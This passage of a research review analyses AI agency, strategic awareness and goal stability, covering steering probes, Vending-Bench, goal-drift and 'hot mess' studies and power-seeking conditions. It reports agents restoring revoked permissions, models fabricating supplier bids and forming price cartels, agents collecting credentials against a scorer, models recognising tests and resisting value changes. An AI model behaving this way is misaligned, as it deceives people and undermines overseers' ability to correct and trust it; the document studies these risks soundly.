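These advantages depend on the planner having no goals of its own. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call such goals ulterior motives, and think it may be hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some. The hospital could look for them by asking for plans that serve different goals, such as favouring local suppliers, and comparing the plans' quality. If the plans got worse whenever the goal would reduce the planner's own role, that would be a warning sign. A planner that refused to break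 the law whatever the goal would be much less worrying, because it would be applying a fixed restriction rather than trying to gain influence.

A system split into separate parts may also perform worse than a single model. Good planners often need to seek out missing information, which ties planning closely to knowledge of the situation. A company might find that one model trained to do everything is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. If it chose that model, there would no longer be messages between the parts for an auditor to read.

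### Adjusting agency inside a model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose changing a model's tendencies while it runs. They focus on three properties they consider separate from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for help. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

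For each property, researchers would record a model's activations in tasks that show a lot of it and tasks that show little. They would then train a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe gives a score for the property, and its weights give a direction in which to push the activations:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha_d v_{d,\ell}$$

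Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction for property $d$, and $\alpha_d$ is the size of the push along that direction. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the direction for persistence were (0.6, −0.8), a push of −0.5 would change them to 1.7 and 1.4. A second probe would measure the result, and a controller would adjust the push until the measurement matched the level the operator had set on a slider.

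The method builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's picture of its user, including age and education. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments on the three agency properties and say their approach needs testing. A tendency that unfolds over hundreds of steps may be harder to find than a belief about a user's age. Reading a property also doesn't guarantee control over it. When Arghal and colleagues changed single layers at the positions where their probes had read a map, the model's choices stayed the same.

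Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to deceive than checks on a model's output because probes read the model's internal signals. That is plausible when a probe only observes. But the slider keeps adjusting the model until the probe's reading reaches the target, and the reading might get there while the behaviour hardly changes, just as holding a match under a thermostat's sensor raises the reading without warming the room.

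Researchers could check whether persistence can be limited separately from capability by running the same tasks at several persistence settings. Suppose lowering persistence cut unauthorised workarounds from 20% of runs to 5%, while success at the assigned work fell only from 80% to 76%. Persistence would then be adjustable without an equal loss of capability. If success instead fell to 20%, lowering persistence would mostly be making the model less capable.

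Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could use such measurements to require tests, set limits for particular industries, help insurers price risk and impose an absolute ceiling on agency. A ceiling would need an agreed way to combine the three scores, which is difficult for the same reasons as other attempts to measure agency with one number. The right setting may also depend on the goal. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. Persistence helps a system keep a water pump running, but it could also lead the system to restart a pump that an engineer has switched off.

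### How much autonomy to allow

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They describe a scale of systems. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then calls tools, then decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as a system gets more control, and that systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

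One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. This check worked because they had independent evidence and a strong reason to doubt the machine. A reviewer who approves hundreds of routine actions a day has neither. Branwen's chess players even made some teams worse. A signature alone adds little safety, so a rule that keeps a person involved needs to specify what that person can see and how much time they have.

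Commercial and military pressure works against limiting agency. Branwen points out that people using Google Maps want to arrive without driving, and that advice is only a substitute. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and countries favours more agentic systems, and that only global coordination can fully solve the problem. They hope that a safer way to get many of the benefits would make such an agreement easier. The pressure is probably strongest where delays matter more than mistakes. It should be weaker in a hospital, where a bad decision can lead to a death and a lawsuit, than in advertising.

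### Limiting tendencies and limiting deployment

Whether agency can be limited separately from capability depends on whether the limit applies to a model or to the system built around it. Tool mode, bounded services and approval rules are mostly deployment limits, which change what the system can access, how long it runs or whose approval it needs. Scientist AI's training and the proposed sliders are meant to limit the model's tendencies, which affect what it tries to do with whatever access it has.

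The system in the earlier example restores a revoked permission in 20 of 50 runs unprompted and in 40 of 50 when told to. If it does so through an administrator account, removing the account might reduce both figures to zero. The system would then be unable to restore permissions, though if its job is to write reports, it may do that job as well as before. Successful training against the tendency might instead reduce the first figure to 4 and leave the second at 40. Only the training would make the system less inclined to restore permissions without making it less able to.

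Developers can already impose deployment limits, and an inspector can check many of them by reading a list of permissions. But these limits no longer apply when a customer connects the same model to a new account. A change to the model's weights persists across deployments until someone retrains the model, but an inspector has to infer the change from tests, which may miss the circumstances in which the old behaviour returns.

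Standing instructions fall between the two. OpenAI's model became far less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. But a customer who replaces them may be using a much more dangerous system than the one OpenAI tested.

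## Strategic awareness and stability, defined and measured

To test a model for a dangerous tendency, an investigator needs a definition they can apply. Strategic awareness (what a system's picture of the world contains) and stability (how long its goals and plans last) are easier to define than agency because they are more specific. Researchers have measured stability in several ways, but they have barely begun to measure strategic awareness. Most of the evidence that seems to bear on strategic awareness is about a related property, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

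### What counts as strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a planning system as strategically aware if the models of the world it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough guide, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could answer two questions about as well as a human can: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also use the same knowledge in its planning.

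Strategic awareness comes in degrees. AlphaGo plans, but its models contain only the Go board, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as strategically aware. He doubts that self-driving cars qualify either, since as he understands it they plan with a simple map of the route and short-term predictions about traffic. His definition doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system. A system qualifies if we would make the same predictions about it as about one that really does plan with this kind of knowledge.

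Several other kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse with strategic awareness. Suppose an AI agent keeps a firm's accounts. It has situational awareness if it knows that it is a language model running on the firm's server, or that today's invoices are part of a test. It has self-knowledge if it knows that it makes mistakes when adding up long columns and should use a calculator. It may also know enough about politics to explain how a finance minister controls colleagues through their budgets. But it has strategic awareness only if its plans draw on a picture of the world in which, for example, an administrator password would let it approve its own payments and make it harder for the IT manager to stop it.

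These kinds of knowledge overlap. A system can't work out how to prevent its own shutdown without knowing roughly what it runs on, so Carlsmith's second question requires some situational awareness. But a model could recognise every test it takes without knowing what anyone could do with an administrator password. Another model could fail to notice that it is running in a data centre, yet describe in detail what an AI system would gain by controlling one.

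### Having the knowledge and using it

Some analysts of AI risk define very capable systems as ones that outperform the best humans at tasks including military, business and political strategy. They assume that such systems will automatically be strategically aware, because outperforming humans at strategy requires modeling power accurately. This is plausible, but only because the definition already includes strategy. A system can be superhuman at a narrower task without any strategic awareness, as AlphaGo is. Carlsmith adds that tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need it, at least at the levels of performance systems had reached when he wrote.

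He still gives reasons to expect progress in AI to lead towards it. Strategic awareness is useful for many tasks, and training a strategically aware planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that does them well. It might also appear as a by-product as systems become more sophisticated. Large language models make the awareness part easy to believe, because they learn from text full of companies, elections, wars and prison escapes, and so pick up a great deal about power whether or not their developers want them to.

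Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to use this knowledge in making plans. He notes that even if a model like GPT-3 had sophisticated enough models of the world, it would not qualify unless it planned with them. An agent checking a mathematical proof presumably never draws on what it has learned about coups. But an agent that considers how useful a password would be, then leaves it alone because it follows a rule against taking passwords, is still strategically aware by the letter of the definition.

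Asking a model Carlsmith's two questions tests only whether it has the knowledge. To find out whether a system uses that knowledge, investigators could change what a source of power would achieve and see whether the system's choices change. Suppose an agent is writing a report and keeps running into a limit on how many files it can open. In half of the runs, the office's documents explain that an administrator account would remove the limit, and in the other half they explain that it would not. The agent's instructions never mention the account.

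If the agent tries to get the account in 15 of the 50 runs where it would help and in 1 of the 50 where it wouldn't, its choices depend on what the access would achieve. If it tries in 15 of the first group and 14 of the second, it probably has a habit of collecting access, like the language model that picked up useless keys. If it never tries, it may be unaware of what the account could do, or it may be holding back. Investigators could distinguish between these two explanations by asking it afterwards what the account would have done.

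The closest thing to evidence of such use comes from a simulated market. The company Andon Labs tests AI systems by having them run simulated vending machines and try to end up with as much money as possible. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models engaged in deceptive and power-seeking behaviour to win, and that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than they had. Fixing prices with competitors makes most sense for a system that represents, at some level, how control over a market affects its income. But the models had been told to maximise money, so this is weak evidence of whether they would seek influence during an unrelated task. They might also have been imitating cartels they had read about.

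### Recognising a test

Researchers have more data on situational awareness, especially on whether models notice that someone is testing them. In 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes every other measurement of its tendencies less trustworthy.

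A tenfold rise in one training run doesn't show that recognition rises by this much in training generally. A higher rate also doesn't always mean that a model is better at telling tests from real work. If it identifies 20% of tests as tests but also suspects 20% of real tasks, it has become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. If it suspects only 1% of real tasks, it can tell the difference quite often. Investigators therefore need to measure both rates. They also tend to detect recognition by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has.

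The Hugging Face attack is a later example from outside a controlled study. The agents had enough situational awareness to know that an automated scorer would judge their work, and they made an elaborate plan in response. They didn't realize the plan was unnecessary because they were mistaken about what the scorer checked.

Test recognition is a proxy that misses most of strategic awareness. It doesn't show whether a system understands what it could do with control of a server, a budget or an official, or whether it uses that understanding to plan. A system that never suspects a test could still steal a password because it sees how useful the password would be. The agents in the attack came closer to strategic awareness when they collected credentials because these might help the group, but nobody has turned that behaviour into a standard measurement.

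### Four kinds of stability

Stability covers at least four properties, and a system can have some without the others. Suppose a library uses an AI agent to buy books and tells it to prioritize children's books.

1. Follow-through is carrying out a plan once it has begun. The agent orders 40 picture books, notices that only 34 have arrived, and asks the supplier about the other six.
2. Goal retention is keeping a goal over a long task. After months of emails from readers who want more crime novels, the agent still puts children's books first.
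3. Consistency is showing the same goal in different contexts. At another branch, where the manager has worded the instruction differently, a copy of the agent sets the same priorities.
4. Resistance to change is acting to keep a goal when someone tries to replace it. The head librarian tells the agent to put large-print books for older readers first, and it goes on ordering picture books.

An agent that forgets the orders it has placed has poor follow-through, but it may still be consistent, choosing children's books every time it orders. An agent that accepts any new priority from the head librarian shows no resistance to her, but it can have excellent goal retention between her instructions. Boddy and Joseph propose three dimensions of agency, including goal persistence, which is close to follow-through in the face of setbacks, and preference rigidity, which is close to consistency.

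The library would want a lot of follow-through, goal retention and consistency. It would also want the agent to resist a new goal emailed by a stranger, but not one from the head librarian. A single stability score would hide this difference.

### Carrying a plan through

The best-known test of follow-through is Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. Backlund and Petersson (2025) explain in *Vending-Bench* that earlier work by METR had found that AI systems gain much less than humans do from extra time. But METR's tasks were complex AI research, so a system might have failed them because they were hard rather than because they were long. Backlund and Petersson therefore chose a long task made up of easy steps.

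The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches for wholesalers, orders products by email, and waits a few days for them to arrive. It then tells a second program, which stands in for a human or robot helper, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. In most of the experiments, the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and search them. A run lasts for 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person with no experience of the task made one five-hour attempt.

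| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 80.3% |
| Human (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 50.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the person did, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it kept track of stock and average daily sales, and found that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its instructions to stock the machine failed. It also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

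This failure began with a false belief about a delivery. The agent could not recover from its mistake and return to the plan, but it did not come to prefer another goal to running the business. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting early events does not adequately explain them. Most models also used their tools less over time, and some spent long periods waiting for the next day.

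Later models do far better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182. We can't compare this directly with the earlier figures because the rules and scoring have changed, but a system that repeatedly lost track of its deliveries would be unlikely to do so well.

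The score doesn't measure follow-through alone. Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers while setting its record, so some of its income may have come from lying. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but scored worse. If it lost money because it refused to deceive people, its lower score doesn't show how well it carries out plans. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer simulation of vending machines at several sites, argues more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Investigators could instead count more specific events, such as orders that an agent paid for but never put on sale.

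### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent that keeps perfect track of its work may still gradually stop doing what it was told to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They were partly interested in intrinsification, in which a system pursues something, such as making money, as a means and ends up treating it as a goal in itself. Since money and influence are useful for most goals, intrinsification could turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one.

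Four language models acted as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The goal in a model's instructions might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news reports about more profitable rivals, and emails from clients and colleagues who were unhappy with its strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. At each step, which represented three months of trading, the model chose what to buy and sell. For comparison, each model also pursued the same goal without any pressure.

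The main drift score is the fall in the share of the available budget that the model invests in line with its goal:

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share without pressure and $\phi_e$ is the share with it. A model that puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. Arike and colleagues ran each experiment with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

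When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. More capable models were not always more stable. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell sharply when the instructions described profit as the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely.

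Arguably, not all of this was a failure. A human fund manager told to maximise profit might still reasonably consider emissions if client after client said they cared about them. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. The score therefore counts some responsiveness to other people as instability. This is less of a problem for the runs with stricter instructions, which left no doubt about what the model should do.

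In another experiment, the model first had to make money so that it could later cut emissions more effectively. It was supposed to return to this original goal once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, by which time it had produced and read more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it bought no measurable amount of the wrong kind of stock, although in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell what it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. When Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end what their goal was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a conflicting one, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs.

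Models in general were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy shares they shouldn't have. An investigator who watches only for harmful actions would miss these failures to act. Similarly, a company's agent might stop collecting customers' data for an old project but never delete the data it already has.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the money-making phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the original instructions and the later decisions was not the main cause. Next, they kept the messages to the models but replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless strings. The models drifted more when the record contained more of these strings, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues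 call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

If they are right, a model can adopt a new goal because its record contains many examples of pursuing it, without rating that goal as better. The record may come from another model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no drift in its purchases, but it began to drift when it continued from a record that GPT-4o mini had produced. This matters for AI agents that take over unfinished work from one another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, likewise concludes that pressure from context can undermine an agent's goals.

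These experiments covered only goals given in a prompt, with a choice between just two goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect results suggest that the test was already too easy for the best models of the time. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models, which routinely work through millions of tokens.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between bias and variance to AI. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has a bias, while one whose readings are right on average but scatter widely has variance. Similarly, an AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, while a system that pursues no goal consistently, which the paper calls a "hot mess", should make different mistakes on each attempt.

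They gave models the same task at least 30 times and calculated how much of the total error came from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over all tasks. A score of 0 means the model's errors are always the same, and a score of 1 means they are entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, the error depends on whether the model's code passes a set of automatic checks. If the code passes a check in a fraction $p$ of attempts, the squared bias for that check is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, the failure rate. The table shows these values for three hypothetical models on a task with two checks, averaged over the checks.

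| Model | Checks passed | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One always, the other never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Each in 50% of attempts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | Each in 90% of attempts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B fail equally often, but A always fails in the same place. The measure is meant to detect this difference. Model C is by far the most reliable of the three, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures are scattered. The score describes only a model's failures, however rare, so a high score doesn't mean that the model behaves erratically most of the time.

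Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this rise. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question or programming task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

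A forum post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, suggests another explanation. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably support more of the possible answers to a question than a short chain can, no matter who is trying to answer it. If so, the experiment doesn't show that models pursue a goal less consistently the longer they think. Either way, someone who relies on a single long attempt can't predict which mistake they will get.

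The results for model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The larger models seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to take a long series of accurate steps towards it.

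*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. He also points out that an AI system with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, although it would almost always achieve its goal. Model C shows that he is right about the measure. A reply on behalf of the paper accepted some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", while its conference abstract says "incoherence".

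The study's evidence about stability mainly concerns consistency. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each attempt had different worked examples before the question, so the context varied slightly. But an agent can behave inconsistently between runs and still be very stable within each one. Suppose an agent develops a different unauthorised goal in each of ten runs and pursues it relentlessly until the run ends. Its errors would have high variance, so comparing the runs would make it look like a hot mess. Each run could still be as dangerous as one by an agent that always has the same bad goal. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that a single measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

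Hägele and colleagues also state an important exception to their conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, so training had presumably not rewarded models for the wrong thing. They worry that if training did reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate, because a more capable model would get better at pursuing what training had rewarded. Developers who train agents on loose goals, such as growing a business, are much closer to that situation.

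### Resisting changes to a goal

The evidence about resistance to change is thinner. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, in which models sometimes resisted changes to their values without being prompted to. Claude 3 Opus was the clearest case. At least some of its resistance protected goals it had acquired in training, and a user can't remove such goals by rewriting a prompt.

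Some evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues (2026), who asked models human-written questions about whether they would try to preserve themselves and whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. They asked each question 30 times, both as multiple choice and with the options removed. The models' errors, meaning answers that conflicted with the safe response, became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt.

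This makes a firm, general preference for avoiding disconnection less likely in that model, since such a preference should produce similar answers. But a model's answers about a hypothetical disconnection are weak evidence of how it would act in a real one. Varied answers are also only partly reassuring. If a model resists in 2% of runs, a test with 30 runs has about a 55% chance of finding no resistance. A company that runs the model 10,000 times should expect about 200 cases.

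The Hugging Face attack is evidence of the opposite problem. Levine notes that hundreds of agents adopted a goal from another agent. An agent that gives up its goal this easily may be easy for its operator to correct, but it is also easy for anyone else to redirect.

A useful test would vary who asks for the change. Suppose the library's agent gets a new priority halfway through a month's orders. In 100 runs the message comes from the head librarian's account, and in another 100 it comes from an unknown address. An agent that accepts the change in 98 of the librarian runs and 3 of the unknown-address runs is behaving well. One that accepts it in 40 runs of each is unreliable both at accepting the librarian's changes and at rejecting a stranger's, and one that accepts it in 2 runs of each has become hard to correct. Investigators should also check what the agent orders afterward, since it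 might agree to the change and then ignore it.

Such a test could also reveal whether increasing one kind of stability reduces another. In the stock-trading experiments, stricter instructions made models much better at keeping their goals. But telling an agent that it has only one goal and must ignore everything else might also make it slower to accept a legitimate correction, a possibility Arike and colleagues did not test.

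### Why task length is not a measure of stability

METR publishes the most widely used measure of how long a task AI systems can manage, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The system itself may need much less time or much more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

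METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview, which is at the edge of what the tests can measure, is a lower bound. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. These problems are far too small to explain the rapid growth since 2023, but the exact values for the newest systems are uncertain.

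People often treat a long horizon as proof that a system can stay on course. One commenter on RobertM's post describes METR's measure as a test of whether systems "maintain coherence over longer spans of time". Boddy and Joseph, however, count METR's work and Vending-Bench among the tests that fail to separate agency from intelligence.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, and a system gets through each one with probability $q$. If a single failure ruins the task, the system finishes with probability $q^n$, and its 50% horizon is:

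$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

A system with $q=0.99$ has a horizon of about 69 steps, whether its failures come from a lack of skill or a lack of stability. The horizon is the same for a system that always pursues its goal but makes a fatal technical mistake in 1% of steps as for one that makes no technical mistakes but stops pursuing its goal in 1% of steps.

Improvements are just as ambiguous. If $q$ rises to 0.995, the horizon doubles to about 138 steps. The first system could achieve this by making half as many mistakes, or by making just as many and repairing half of them. Repairing a mistake requires the skill to see what went wrong and the persistence to go back. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a similar idea from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors. He suggests that a system's effective capability toward an objective is roughly its total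 capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Measuring the product doesn't reveal either factor.

METR also measures time horizons only on tasks it has assigned. To score high, a system must keep to a task long enough to finish it, so a high score is evidence of some follow-through and goal retention. It doesn't show whether the system would pursue the same goal in another context or let someone change the goal. A system that dropped its task to pursue another aim would score low, as it would on the block-building tests of goal-directedness.

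Investigators could separate skill from stability by testing the steps of a long task one at a time. If a system succeeds at 99% of the individual steps, it should complete a task of 60 such steps about 55% of the time. If it completes only 30%, something goes wrong when the steps are joined. Investigators could then check the records of the failed runs to see whether the system lost track of its plan, replaced its goal, or carried an early mistake into later steps. The comparison only works if each step is as difficult alone as it is in the full task, which is harder to arrange as tasks grow longer and steps depend more on earlier ones.

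## Whether these two properties cover what matters for safety

Suppose an evaluator knows what a system can do, how well it understands power, and how long its goals and plans last. On one view, learning that the system is an agent would then tell the evaluator nothing more about how dangerous it is. In symbols, let $H$ be serious harm, $C$ capability, $W$ strategic awareness, $S$ stability and $A$ being an agent. The claim is:

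$$P(H\mid C,W,S,A)=P(H\mid C,W,S)$$

In a hypothetical group of 200 equally capable systems, half are agents. Eighty of the agents and ten of the non-agents have both strategic awareness and stability. Of the systems with both properties, 30% cause serious harm, compared with 10% of the rest, and these rates are the same for agents and non-agents. In total, 26 of the 100 agents cause serious harm, but only 12 of the 100 non-agents do. Agency looks like a source of danger in these totals, but the difference disappears when the evaluator compares systems with the same awareness and stability.

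No author seems to have made this claim in full, so it is reconstructed from ideas that appear separately in the literature. The closest is the sceptical view in *Agency is not a natural kind* that agency is only a summary of other facts, but the post doesn't reduce those facts to awareness and stability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that agency isn't risky in itself and becomes dangerous in combination with other capabilities, but it still counts agency as a contributing factor. Boddy and Joseph treat persistence as part of agency, not as a replacement for it. By contrast, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats agency as a separate parameter, with scenarios that range from catastrophe by default to advanced systems that are more like tools.

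The two properties do explain some cases well. They explain why a chess engine is harmless, since it has stability without strategic awareness. They also explain why people worry less about a chatbot, even one that can describe how coups succeed, than about the same model working on a project for months.

### Two lists of what power-seeking requires

In 2025, Carlsmith set out the conditions an AI system must meet before it seeks power in the way that people who fear losing control of AI usually imagine. It must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour in the given situation. It must consider plans that involve gaining power and be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chooses. It must also care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time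 to benefit from hacking into more computers. Finally, its incentives must, on balance, favour seeking power.

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already described goal-directed agency itself in terms of six abilities. A system can have a lot of one ability and little of another. The table sorts both lists by the properties in the reduction, though the sorting is debatable, especially for flexibility.

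| Condition | Whose list | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Can make plans | Carlsmith | Capability |
| Planning drives its behaviour | Carlsmith | Remains |
| Carries out the plan it chose | Carlsmith | Stability |
| Considers power-seeking options | Carlsmith | Awareness, mostly |
| Cares about consequences | Carlsmith | Remains |
| Looks far enough ahead | Carlsmith | Remains |
| Incentives favour seeking power | Carlsmith | Remains |
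| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Ngo | Awareness |
| Planning: considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Ngo | Capability, mostly |
| Consequentialism: judges plans by their outcomes | Ngo | Remains |
| Scale: takes account of distant and long-term effects | Ngo | Remains |
| Coherence: works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Ngo | Stability |
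| Flexibility: changes its plans when circumstances change | Ngo | Stability, if that includes getting round obstacles |

Awareness mostly covers whether a system considers power-seeking options, but not fully, because a system can know that an option exists and still never think of it while planning. As Carlsmith points out, an employee may know how to start embezzling money without ever having considered it.

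Planning far ahead is different from having a stable goal, though the two are easy to confuse. A call-centre system might spend ten years trying to end every call politely within five minutes. Its goal is stable, but it never plans more than five minutes ahead, so it has little use for influence that takes months to acquire.

Six of the thirteen rows remain, and they mostly concern what kind of goal the system has and whether that goal guides its actions. Incentives show how much this can matter. Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion) and how content she is in her job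 (satisfaction). Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI system would calculate expected values, but a simple formula shows how these factors interact. If $p$ is the chance of success, she steals when:

$$p\,(\text{ambition}-\text{inhibition})-(1-p)\,(\text{failure aversion})>\text{satisfaction}$$

If her ambition is 100, inhibition 10, failure aversion 40 and satisfaction 20, the left side is 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 40, or 25, so she steals. If her inhibition is 30 instead, the left side falls to 15 and she stays in her job. She understands the payment system equally well in both versions and is equally steady in her aims, so an evaluator who measured only her capability, awareness and stability would have to rate both as equally risky.

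This shows that the two properties leave something out, but it doesn't show that the missing factor is agency. Few people would say that a scrupulous employee is less of an agent than a thief. Ngo likewise notes that a highly agentic AI system might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans. Defending agency as a separate source of risk requires a case in which the missing factor is part of agency.

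### A truthful system that understands power

Consider a question-answering system that knows a great deal about how people gain power and how it could gain some itself. Its only aim is to answer truthfully, and no amount of pressure changes that aim. It scores as high as possible on both awareness and stability, yet it seems to pose little danger of acting against anyone's wishes. (Someone could still use its answers to do harm.)

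The phrase "aims to answer truthfully" can describe two different goals, and the difference matters for safety. Suppose a user asks whether a factory will close by December, and the evidence supports a probability of 60%. A system whose goal is for each answer to fit the evidence says 60% and does nothing more. A system whose goal is for as many of its predictions as possible to come true might predict that the factory will close, then write to the factory's bank to make sure it closes. Both systems have knowledge of how a bank can close a factory, and both keep their goals indefinitely. Only the second has a consequentialist goal, meaning a goal about what happens in the world as a result of its actions.

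The safer version can still be hard to specify. Carlsmith notes that a goal that isn't about outcomes can still give a system reason to pursue them. An AI system might want only to act as an imagined ideal judge would approve, but if the judge would approve of curing a disease, money and laboratories become useful to it. Similarly, if a truthful system concluded that truthfulness required it to collect better evidence, more computers and access might become useful to it.

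Ngo counts consequentialism as part of agency, while Carlsmith lists it under motivation. The two truthful systems therefore differ in agency under Ngo's classification, and the reduction fails. Under Carlsmith's, a defender of the reduction could say that they differ only in motivation.

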